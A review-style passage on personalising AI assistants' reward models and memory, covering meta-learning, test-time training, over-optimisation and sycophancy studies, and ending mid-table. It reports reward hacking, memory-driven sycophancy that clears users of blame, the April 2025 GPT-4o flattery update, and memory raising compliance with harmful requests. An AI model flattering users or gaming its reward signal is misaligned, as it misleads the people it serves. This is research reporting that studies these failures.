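The system learns the shared starting weights and features from people whose choices it already has. It sets aside 90% of a person's comparisons and takes one small training step from the starting weights on the other 10%. It then tests the adjusted weights on the comparisons it set aside, and changes the starting weights and features so that the same small step would have predicted those comparisons better. After many rounds with many people, the system adapts to a new user by taking one step or a few from the learned starting point. One small step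 can't move the weights far, so a new user's choices adjust the starting point without replacing it, much as five real choices adjusted the ten imaginary ones.

The rehearsal also counts people more heavily when the adjusted weights still predict their choices badly. Otherwise, the system could do well on average with a starting point that suits the majority but is far from the weights that fit unusual users.

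The starting point matters. When Cai and colleagues fitted each PRISM user's weights separately, without the rehearsals, accuracy for new users fell from 64.9% to 63.1%, below the shared model's 64.2%. But even with the rehearsals, the method beat the shared model by less than a point. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users was only about 38%, worse than guessing. Some of that shortfall must be luck, because when each person has only a few test choices, some people will score badly even if the model is generally as good at predicting their preferences as anyone else's.

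### Past choices in the prompt or in the weights

Reward models may not learn which answers a user prefers from past comparisons in the prompt, even though this approach seems to avoid the sparsity problem because the language model has already learned a great deal about what people like. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models to use such comparisons, then swapped the chosen and rejected labels in some of them so that the prompt described someone with the opposite taste. The models still kept about 86% of the predictions they had originally got right.

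The models did use the past comparisons in the prompt. On a dataset of simulated users with conflicting standards, these comparisons raised a small model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, but it scored only 53% on new pairs. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models had learned shortcuts, such as recognising which questions a person had asked before, and had made little use of which answer the person chose.

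Their alternative, called P-TTT, is a kind of test-time training, which means that the model adjusts some of its own weights while it is in use. As the model reads an answer, it turns it into a long list of numbers, k. For each past comparison, P-TTT changes a small part of the model's weights, W, as follows:

W ← W + η v (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

Here k⁺ comes from the answer the user chose and k⁻ from the one she rejected. The vector v points in a direction that raises the final score, and η sets the size of the change. After this change, a new answer's score rises if its numbers resemble those of answers she chose and falls if they resemble those of answers she rejected. The formula needs no further training for each user. Past comparisons also no longer have to be in the prompt, which makes scoring 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast.

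Swapping the labels reverses the sign of every change P-TTT makes, so the labels are more likely to affect its predictions than they are with prompting. In the same test, P-TTT reversed 78% of its predictions, while prompting reversed 14%. On new pairs from the simulated users with conflicting standards, P-TTT scored 75%, Meta Reward Modeling 70% and a shared model 50%.

A good model shouldn't reverse every prediction when the labels change, because some answers are better for everybody. But when a shared model does no better than chance, almost all the useful information is personal, and a model that ignores the labels misses it. The experiments used models with half a billion and one billion parameters, tiny by current standards, and larger models may use the labels better. After extra training, P-GenRM, the prompt-based method of Zhang and colleagues, did benefit from real users' past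 choices.

### Which method works best?

These methods are hard to rank because the same one can perform very differently when different researchers test it. Bose et al. and Lee et al. both used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which each simulated user's preferences combine the scores of ten existing reward models. The table gives the share of new users' choices that each method predicted correctly in the most diverse version of the dataset.

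| Method | Tested by Bose and colleagues | Tested by Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| VPL | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| PAL | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| LoRe | 93.3% | 88.6% |
| PReF | not tested | 81.1% |
| VRF | not tested | 95.1% |

In each column, the paper's proposed method comes first. LoRe beats the shared model by seven points in one test and loses by two in the other. PReF scored 94% on people whose choices it had trained on but 81% on newcomers. Results on real people are no more stable. Bose and colleagues report 71% for LoRe on new PRISM users, while Cai and colleagues got 63% and Lee and colleagues 60%, both slightly below a shared model.

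The results may differ partly because of how much each group let the shared model learn. Bose and colleagues froze an existing reward model and trained only a small layer on top. Lee and colleagues trained a whole language model, though a small one, so training could improve more of their shared model. Whatever the reason, the results support Ryan and colleagues' advice to train a good shared model first. A developer should then check that the personal method beats the shared model on people who weren't in the training data.

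### Choosing what to ask

All these methods work better if the first few choices are informative, so it helps to pick questions carefully during the cold start. If the novelist's first five comparisons are all between long and short answers, the system learns about length and nothing about bluntness, whichever method it uses.

PReF reduces the number of choices it needs by selecting which comparisons to show the user. After each choice, many sets of weights still fit what the user has picked, so PReF looks for the pair of answers on which those sets' predictions differ most. It does this by maximizing √(dᵀH⁻¹d), where d is the difference between the two answers' features and H adds up the differences from earlier pairs. A pair therefore ranks high when it differs in a way that earlier pairs did not. The system then writes two answers that differ in roughly that way. In Shenfeld and colleagues'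 tests, 15 choices selected like this were as useful as more than 40 random ones.

A questionnaire takes time, and many users will skip it. *T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead learns preferences during ordinary use. The system writes two answers to each request. For the first, it picks each word that looks best given what it knows about the user. For the second, it adds a bonus for words where it is uncertain about the user's preferences. The user picks an answer, and the system retrains a small reward model on all the user's choices so far, which better informs the next two answers. The drawback is that the user has to read two answers each time, one of them written partly to learn the user's preferences.

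In tests where GPT-4o played a user with a single preference, such as for concise answers, most of the improvement came in the first 20 choices. Scores peaked after 40 to 60 choices and then stayed level or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to possible overfitting.

They also reversed some of the 100 choices to imitate careless users. Reversing 37 barely lowered the score, from 0.656 to 0.649, which they take as a sign that the method is robust. With 49 reversed, the choices contain almost no information about what the user wants, yet the score was still 0.610, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward model. More than three-quarters of the gain remained, so much of the improvement in this test probably came from something other than the user's choices.

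### How many people, and how different?

Every pooled method depends on the people who supplied the original data. Barreto and colleagues work out how far a model's error on its training data can lie from its error across the whole population. Suppose that m people each judge n pairs of answers, and that the error on each judgement lies between 0 and 1. For any given model, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than:

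(1/3m) · [g + √(g² + 18gm(V/n + B))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V measures how much the error varies from one judgement to another by the same person, and B measures how much the average error varies from person to person. Only V is divided by n, the number of answers per person, so more answers from the same people reduce the uncertainty from V, but the uncertainty from B remains however many answers they give. Adding people reduces both, and the gap shrinks towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of people.

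Suppose V is 0.05 and B is 0.02. With 95% confidence, ten answers from each of 100 people give a limit of 0.057. Unlimited answers from the same 100 people lower it only to 0.053. One answer from each of 1,000 people gives 0.024, with the same total number of answers as the first option. For a fixed number of answers, the limit is always lowest when every answer comes from a different person.

Developers shouldn't follow that advice literally when they train a personalised model, because the limit applies to a given model, which they still have to find. One answer from each person can't show which preferences go together, such as whether people who like blunt notes also like short ones. Learning shared features requires several answers from each person, and then as many people as the budget allows.

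Having many users isn't enough if they are too alike. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) studies when a system with shared features and personal weights can learn to give every user the best answer. Total regret is the sum, over all rounds, of how much worse the system's top answer is for the user than the best one available. Kang proves that it can stay below a fixed ceiling, however long the system runs, if the users' weights together span every feature direction that could change which answer is best for someone. Without that variety, no learner in a broad class can guarantee a ceiling, and in the worst case total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

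To see what spanning means, suppose that three users have weights on bluntness and brevity of (1, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, −1). They disagree strongly, but each gives the two features equal weight, so their choices depend only on the sum. If the system mistakes a bit of bluntness for an equal amount of brevity, none of their choices will expose the mistake. Adding a thousand more users like them won't help, but adding one user with weights of (1, −1) would.

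The proof assumes that every user has a clear favourite among the possible answers, with no near ties. In Kang's simulation, regret builds up early and then levels off, which fits the theory. But the assumption held in that simulation, so the result doesn't show how badly the method performs when the assumption fails.

Kang's main theorems also cover a fixed set of users, all of whom supply data. For a newcomer, Kang points to a similar condition in research on transfer learning, where a model can reuse what it learned on old tasks only if those tasks were varied enough. The formula for the score suggests what would happen without that variety. Suppose the novelist loves jokes in the margins, but nobody in the training data cared about jokes either way. Nothing in training would have led the system to learn a feature for them. When she picks the funny answers, the system would attribute her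 choices to something else those answers share, perhaps informality, and start giving her chatty notes without jokes.

More choices from her won't fix this. In the opening example, the pooled estimate would eventually reach her true rate, because enough of her own choices would outweigh any prior. Here her choices can only change the weights on features that were learned from other people's choices, so the system settles on the nearest taste it can represent. If its predictions for her stay poor after dozens of choices, the system might fall back on the shared model or start training a separate one. Adding a line to a written profile may be the easiest fix, since a language model can recognize jokes whether or not earlier users cared about them.

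## What goes wrong when a model fits one person too closely?

A reward model trained only on the novelist's choices could learn that she loves jokes in the margins, even if nobody else does. It could also overfit, learning accidents of her record that make it worse at predicting her new choices. The accident might be a slip, such as a choice she made while half asleep. It might be the setting, if she made nearly all her choices while getting help with code. Or it might be an error in the model's scores that does little harm until the system drafts many answers and shows her the highest-scoring one. These problems need different remedies, and more data from her reliably fixes only the slips.

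### Learning from slips

Suppose the novelist usually picks blunt notes over gentle ones, but picks the gentle notes 15% of the time for reasons the record can't reveal. A model can do no better than predicting "blunt" every time, which is right 85% of the time. In general, if a person departs unpredictably from their usual answer a fraction e of the time, no model can predict more than about 1 − e of their answers to such questions. The Bradley–Terry formula implies the same limit. When it correctly gives one answer a 73% chance, the best guess is still wrong 27% of the time.

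A model that beats this limit on the novelist's past choices has memorised some of her slips, which makes it less accurate on new comparisons. For example, a model that finds the most similar past comparison and repeats her choice there would reproduce her record perfectly. On a new comparison, it is right only if the old and new choices are both typical or both slips, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². When e is 0.15, that is 74.5%, about ten percentage points lower than for a model that ignores the slips.

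Developers can catch this by testing the model on choices held out of training. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) adds a control by predicting each person's held-out choices twice, once with the preferences fitted to that person and once with those fitted to a randomly chosen other user. If both predict equally well, the model has learned nothing useful about that person in particular, though it may have learned something about people in general.

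Slips also limit how much personalisation can achieve. Dong and colleagues define the room for personalisation as the gap between a shared model's accuracy and the consistency of a person's choices. If a shared model already predicts 80% of the novelist's choices and she is 85% consistent, a perfect model of her would gain only five points. They guess that people's consistency is at most 0.9, by analogy with the reliability of 0.7 to 0.9 that psychologists look for in questionnaires. The figure is rough, because questionnaire reliability doesn't measure the share of answers a person would repeat. Dong and colleagues also expect more slips when people care little about the subject or when the two answers hardly differ.

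### A preference in the wrong setting

Some choices that look like slips have a good reason. Suppose 18 of the novelist's 20 comparisons are about code for her website, and she picked the shorter answer each time. In the other two, she was writing about her father's death and picked the longer answer. Overall, she chose the shorter answer 90% of the time. If the system stores that as a general preference for short answers, it will give her two sentences the next time she writes about her father. Another hundred choices about code would only reinforce this mistake.

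In *EXACT*, Yu, Xing and Xue (2026) looked for such reversals in existing data on people's choices. One person chose numbered steps for cooking lasagne but flowing prose for last-minute exam tips. The lasagne choice is weak evidence of a preference for steps, because the other answer only said that there are many great recipes, and most people would have picked the one with the recipe. But the idea has support in research on decision-making. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people construct many of their preferences to suit the task in front of them.

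EXACT, the method in the paper, stores preferences separately for each past request. For each comparison, it picks from a fixed list of attributes, such as concise, formal and empathetic, the few that most raise the language model's probability of writing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one. When a new request arrives, EXACT finds the most similar past request and adds its attributes to the prompt. It would add "concise" for a question about code, and for a message about the novelist's father it would add the attributes that fit her earlier choice on that subject. EXACT did better than other methods that steer a language model as it answers, and its extra steps took only about 5% of the answering time.

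Each answer can depend on a single past comparison, so a mistake in that comparison goes directly into the prompt. Dividing a record by setting always increases this risk, because each setting has fewer comparisons to offset a mistake. Twenty comparisons divided among four settings leave about five for each. Other people's data can also help. If most people want longer replies when they are grieving, the system can assume that the novelist does too until she shows otherwise.

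Assistants with a written memory face the same problem with facts. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) examines whether a person would think of a stored preference when making the request. Someone ordering food will always remember that they are vegetarian but might not think of their liking for Sichuan cooking. Neither fact is relevant when they check the weather.

In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how well assistants leave such facts out. They wrote 1,700 questions based on long conversations with 20 people, and tried six language models with and without four memory systems. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, GPT-4o-mini without a memory scored 99.9 out of 100 for avoiding needless personal references. It scored 77.6 with a simple search of past conversations and 38.0 with MemU, a system that builds a fuller picture of the user. A model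 without a memory has nothing personal to bring up, so the difference between the two memory systems is more informative. On the whole benchmark, which also covers repetition and flattery, adding a memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

The problem seems to be that the memory systems returned stored facts even when none were relevant, and that the language models then gave those facts more than twice as much attention per token as the user's question. Filtering or compressing the retrieved memories helped somewhat, but often made the assistants worse at using relevant ones.

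Most of those language models date from 2024 and 2025. In *PersonaMem-v3*, Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 200 artificial users, whose histories they built from anonymised activity on Meta's platforms. Their examples of misuse include a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery, and a lecture about preparing for a presentation in reply to a question about buying a car.

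The researchers found no way of storing a history that was best for every model. GPT-5.5 scored 75.4% for restraint when it read a user's full history and 71.0% when it read a short written memory instead. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 57.0% with the full history and 69.9% with the written memory. On questions where it should not have mentioned a sensitive event, Gemini revealed private information 36.6% of the time with the full history and 6.5% with the written memory. When they swapped the memories that the two models had written, GPT-5.5 did worse with Gemini's and Gemini did better with GPT-5.5's. Developers therefore need to test a memory with the model that will read it.

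### Why the highest score disappoints

A reward model can be fairly accurate and still mislead a system that picks the highest-scoring answer. Suppose the system drafts sixteen answers for the novelist. Their true value to her follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 1. Her reward model's score for each draft is the true value plus a random error with a spread of s.

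The highest of sixteen draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 spreads above the mean. The scores vary more than the true values, because they include the errors, and their spread is √(1 + s²). So the winning score averages

predicted value = 1.77 · √(1 + s²)

True value accounts for only 1/(1 + s²) of the variance in the scores. On average, the same share of the winning score is real:

delivered value = 1.77 / √(1 + s²)

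The table also shows how often a model with each size of error would rank two random drafts in the right order.

| Spread of error, s | Pairs ranked correctly | Predicted value | Delivered value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 75% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 65% | 3.95 | 0.79 |

As the model's errors grow, the predicted score of the draft it picks rises while the draft's actual quality falls, because the top-scoring draft tends to be one that the model happened to overrate. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the general formula for this effect and notes that animal breeders use the same one, since only the inherited part of a prize animal's advantage passes to its offspring.

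The bottom row is plausible, because the best per-user models predict roughly 65% of people's choices in the PRISM data. Some of the wrong predictions come from people's own mistakes in choosing, so the models' errors are probably smaller than s = 2 suggests, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much smaller.

A system that keeps updating faces the same problem whenever it tests a change to a profile. Suppose a change makes the novelist's answers worse by 1, and the system measures its effect with an error whose spread is also 1. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too favourable by 1.53 on average. If the system tries many changes and keeps those that seem to help, it will keep some that make the answers worse.

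### When more selection makes answers worse

In the sixteen-draft example, the delivered value keeps rising with more drafts, only more slowly than the predicted value. Real reward models can do worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) recounts an influential 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed reward model in place of human judges and trained other reward models on its choices. As they optimised harder against the trained models, the scores from the fixed model rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

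The decline is possible because a reward model's errors can be much larger for unusual answers, and a wider search finds more of those answers. Suppose that one draft in a hundred has a quirk that the model badly overrates. A batch of 16 drafts has a 15% chance of containing at least one such draft, and a batch of 512 has a 99% chance. If the blunt notes that the novelist liked also happened to be numbered lists, her model may have learned to reward numbering, and it could give its highest score to a numbered list of forty complaints.

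Cai and colleagues warn that personal reward models are especially prone to this, because they learn from little and often narrow feedback. Aouad and colleagues give a formula for how little feedback limits the benefit of selection. With M comparisons, the gain over an average answer can be no larger than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true values, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request. K measures how far selection moves the system from its usual output. When the system picks the best of N drafts, K is log N − (N − 1)/N. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit, so extra drafts can't raise the limit once K passes the other term.

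If the novelist has made 20 comparisons and p is 0.05, the limit stops rising at about seven drafts. With 200 comparisons, it stops at about 56. These figures are rough, since p is hard to know and a system that pools other people's data can use more than her comparisons. But they suggest that a system should search less widely for a new user than for one it has served for years.

Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and picked from up to 8,192 drafts. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people throughout, so the result still needs testing on human choices.

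More data won't help if the model has the wrong form. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a model fitted to unlimited, error-free data is accurate on average, yet the option it picks is worth nothing. A per-user model that gives bluntness a fixed weight could fail this way. The novelist may like blunter notes up to a point but hate cruel ones. If her record contains no cruel notes, the fixed weight fits all her past choices, and the model gives the most cruel draft the highest score.

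Accuracy on pairs is therefore a poor guide to how well a reward model picks the best draft. Ma and colleagues had six reward models each pick the best of sixteen drafts, then compared the quality of the picks with each model's accuracy on their benchmark of personal preferences. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.26, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. For two older benchmarks, it was only 0.09. With six models, even 0.26 could easily be due to chance. Rezk and colleagues found similarly weak links when they used per-user models to steer answers word by word.

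### One reward model per person

The broadest test of what personal training gains and costs is still the one by Dong and colleagues, from 2025. They compared eight methods on three datasets:

- In P-SOUPS, six simulated users have opposite tastes in expertise, level of detail and style, so every pair of answers divides them.
- In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models play the users, and 87% of pairs cause some disagreement.
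- In TL;DR, five real annotators chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and 49% of pairs caused some disagreement.

The simplest personal method, a separate reward model for each user, came second overall. The top method pooled data through a learned vector for each user and improved on the separate models by up to 6%. The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% where users disagreed strongly. On TL;DR, where the annotators mostly agreed, nearly all methods performed about equally well. Putting a user's past choices in the prompt did little better than guessing on every dataset.

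One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The shared model failed for this user, the separate model worked well, and the pooled model worked only partly.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether fitting a reward model to one user weakens its other abilities. They took a model already trained to recognise safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one user's choices. Before and after, they tested it on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Training on simulated users' choices made the model better at predicting those users but lowered its safety and reasoning scores by up to 20%, a loss the researchers call the personalisation tax. Training on real annotators' choices barely changed its prediction accuracy or its RewardBench scores.

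A plausible explanation is that the same weights store the user's tastes and the model's judgement of safety, so changing one disturbs the other. The TL;DR result suggests that further training doesn't always cause this disturbance, since the loss appeared where there was a lot to learn about the user.

The study can't show how large the tax is in current assistants. Dong and colleagues built their reward models on Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and the poor result for past choices in the prompt probably reflects that model's limits. The scores measure how a reward model ranks answers, and the researchers didn't test whether an assistant trained with it would write unsafe ones. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also seem to personalise through text rather than separate weights for each user.

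The conditions were also unusually favorable to separate models, because the simulated users made no mistakes and each supplied thousands of comparisons. The good results for one model per person therefore don't show much about how well it would work for someone like the novelist, who has made only 20 choices, some of them mistakes.

No direct replication on newer models seems to exist. The closest later evidence is about written memory. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) sent harmful requests to assistants that had stored ordinary, harmless facts about a user. In most categories of harm, the requests succeeded more often than with the same language model without a memory. The increase was smallest with Mem0, which stores abstract summaries, and larger with systems that keep detailed episodes, such as MemOS. So personalising through text also reduces safety, even though the language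 model's weights stay the same.

### Holding a personal model back

The standard defence against slips is regularisation, a penalty for moving far from a default, like the one PReF puts on large weights. If the penalty is too strong, the model also misses the person's real preferences. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) measured the effect of penalty strength in a system that learns people's taste in images. Accuracy on held-out choices was highest, at about 77.3%, with a mild penalty of 0.03, and fell to about 74.7% with a penalty of 1.

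A similar penalty, usually applied when a language model moves away from its earlier behaviour, helps against over-optimisation. Liu and colleagues describe it as a form of regularisation, and Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests relaxing it as comparisons accumulate. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, instead restrict the reward model itself. They let only a few features contribute to each score, to stop the model rewarding superficial features such as length. They report much less over-optimisation than with standard reward models, but they tested a shared model, not personal ones.

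None of this helps when the model applies a preference in the wrong setting. Weakening the novelist's preference for brevity would make the answers she gets about code a little too long, and the answers about her father would still be too short.

Another approach is to adjust the model's predictions for uncertainty. VRF, the method of Lee and colleagues, does this when it learns from comparisons. If typical preferences lead to different verdicts on a pair of answers, VRF divides the predicted gap between their scores by √(1 + πv/8), where v is the variance of those verdicts. A gap of 1.3 normally means a 79% chance that the user picks the higher-scoring answer, but a variance of 4 lowers that chance to 69%. The prediction then reflects the uncertainty, but the same answer still scores higher.

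To change which draft is chosen, the system has to lower the scores of the drafts it is least sure about. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to imitate part of the reward model's internal processing on typical answers. If the imitation is poor for a new draft, the draft is probably unusual, so the system subtracts a penalty from its score. On school maths problems, a reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy at its best and fell to 71.5% when it chose from 512 drafts. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 drafts. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty. Ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical draft did best on these problems, ending at 22.1%.

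A typical draft is easier to trust on these problems because they have right answers. But a person with rare tastes may want the drafts that the penalty removes. If the novelist loves jokes in the margins and few drafts contain any, the penalty could remove every draft that does.

A frozen shared core, as in the designs with shared features and personal weights, also limits the damage. A few slips can change only the personal weights, while what the model has learned about good answers in the shared core stays intact. In tests by Shenfeld and colleagues, such a design needed far less data from each person than a separate model did.

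But freezing the core doesn't guarantee safe answers. The assistants with written memories complied with more harmful requests even though their language models didn't change at all. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a shared safety model that filters or constrains the personal model's preferences. They haven't tested this, but such a filter could check the finished answer without using the user's profile, so errors in the profile wouldn't affect the check.

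## Does adapting to a person make a system flatter them or narrow what they see?

A reward model can predict the novelist's choices very well and still lead the assistant to give her bad advice, since people sometimes pick an answer because it agrees with them. Agreeing with or praising a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant is called sycophancy. Testing on held-out choices catches overfitting but not this problem, because if the novelist likes to hear that she is right, a model that has learned this will predict her new choices better.

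Suppose an answer scores higher with her if it is useful and if it agrees with what she already thinks. Criticism of her dull middle scores 0.5 more than praise for usefulness, and agreement adds 0.8. With no information about her, a system might put the odds that she likes the middle at even. Praise and criticism then each have an expected agreement bonus of 0.4, so criticism wins by 0.5. Later she mentions in another chat that she is proud of her slow middle, and the system saves the remark. Praise now gets the full 0.8 and wins by 0.3. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a 57% chance that she picks the praise. That prediction may be exactly right, but a system that always shows the top-scoring answer will praise the middle every time.

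A person's approval rewards the system for agreeing with her, and the system can use her profile to work out which answers agree with her views. The amount of harm depends on how strongly people reward agreement and how readily language models use a profile to agree with them.

### Do people reward agreement?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared 11 language models with people who answered the same requests for advice. The models affirmed what the user had done or planned 49% more often than the people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

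Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how this affects users. In one, 800 participants each discussed a conflict from their own life with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Participants whose actions the model endorsed were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even so, participants across the experiments rated the endorsing answers 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again. Some described the endorsing model as "objective" or "fair".

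Cheng and colleagues studied sycophancy in general, not per-user models. They measured people's intentions straight after a conversation or a single reply, so the results don't show whether opinions change permanently. They compared two extremes, with no neutral model in between. But per-user models learn from ratings like the ones in this study, and a model trained on these ratings would learn to endorse the user.

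People's preference for agreeable answers is weaker in ordinary preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how agreeable the chosen and rejected answers were in three datasets of human choices. In Chatbot Arena, the chosen answer was more agreeable in 28.4% of comparisons and less agreeable in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points, and the rest were ties. The gap was 10.6 points in an Anthropic dataset of choices by paid crowdworkers, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which collects choices from people in five countries. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

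When users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap rose to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but was slightly negative in Community Alignment. The Chatbot Arena votes are probably the better guide to what a per-user model would learn, because its visitors vote on answers to their own requests, as users of a personalised assistant do.

AI judges can also push a system towards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading criteria for 20 values they had picked as likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. The criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers that validate the user's views. The researchers then trained one small model on each set of criteria and another on criteria that favoured the opposite value. The models trained on the original values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9%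 for those trained on the opposites. The difference is small, but some per-user systems write their own criteria from a person's record, and they could easily turn "likes encouragement" into "don't contradict her".

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

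OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

Approval misled OpenAI again when it decided whether to launch the new model. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test before launch measured sycophancy, and the company relied on the users' reaction.

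The update also changed how the model used memory. OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but found no evidence that it did so broadly. So the episode mainly shows that pooled ratings can make a shared model flatter its users. One person's ratings would push a per-user model in the same direction, with fewer ratings from people who dislike flattery to counteract them.

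### What a memory profile adds

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test how memory affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 American students asked a chatbot built on GPT 4.1 Mini their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five language models ten personal dilemmas, adapted from Reddit posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with a question like "Was I wrong?". An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

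Each model answered with no context, with a student's conversations in the prompt, and with a short memory profile distilled from those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic answers without context and the percentage-point change with each kind of context.

| Model | No context | User's conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
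| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a profile, Gemini 2.5 Pro cleared the user of blame in about three in four cases, up from about three in ten. Oddly, the short profile raised this rate more than the conversations it summarised did. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, while the raw conversations did not. Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction mattered more than the profile's contents. In the two models they checked, sycophancy also didn't depend significantly on how well the model understood the student's personality.

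Some models became more agreeable even when the added text did not come from a user. As a control, the researchers filled the prompt with unrelated conversations that ChatGPT had generated about facts and writing tasks. Sycophantic answers rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 for GPT 4.1 Mini, although the models could not have learned from these conversations what the student wanted to hear. The students' own conversations added 12 points for Gemini, so perhaps only three of those points were related to the student.

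In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain suggested to Zewe that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. Models may also copy the obliging tone of the earlier replies in the prompt. The Llama figure is the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with 55% of the unrelated contexts and the researchers had to leave those out.

Longer context alone doesn't seem to make models more sycophantic in general. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put 32,000 tokens of maths, science and coding questions before a request, inappropriate agreement fell by an average of 1.45 points across 14 models. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) found no effect from neutral text in the one model it checked. The rise in sycophancy during long chats therefore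 probably depends on the model and the kind of conversation. Deleting a profile may not eliminate sycophancy in a long chat, and comparing a profile with an empty prompt can't show whether the facts in the profile caused the change.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a better control, a different user's profile. They wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular artificial user, and counted agreement only where the user's claim needed correction or qualification. Placing that user's profile directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, while a different user's profile changed it little. The profile's content therefore matters, at least when it bears on the question. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, and it shrank when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

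Models also agreed inappropriately more often when messages signalled less openness to disagreement. Without any profile, they did so for 34.2% of messages that signalled little openness and 14.0% of those that signalled a lot.

### Mirroring a person's views

A system can also flatter people by presenting the world as they already see it. Jain and colleagues asked two models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Student participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how closely the answers matched their own politics.

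Adding the student's conversations made no significant difference overall, but it did when the model could infer the student's views. The researchers checked this by having the model guess those views and asking the student whether the guess was right. Explanations were about a quarter to half a point closer to the student's own politics when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it couldn't infer them. This fits the example of the slow middle, where the system couldn't gain from agreeing until it had learned the novelist's opinion.

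In a stronger test, *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) took profiles that stated a preference for one option over another and swapped the two. The model's answer switched to the opposite side in 94.8% of cases. A model could answer these questions without knowing anything about the user, so the profile should have made little difference to its position.

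### Three costs in thirteen models

The same paper measured three side effects of personalisation in 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a user profile and memories of past conversations, the models scored on average 45.9 points lower for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7 lower for preference narrowing and 61.7 lower for sycophantic bias than they did with no information about the user. The scales run from 0 to 100, and lower scores are worse. The headline figures present these falls as percentages.

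| What a high score means | No user information | Profile and memory | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer leaves out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 54 | 45.9 |
| The answer includes the options useful to this user | 81 | 40 | 41.7 |
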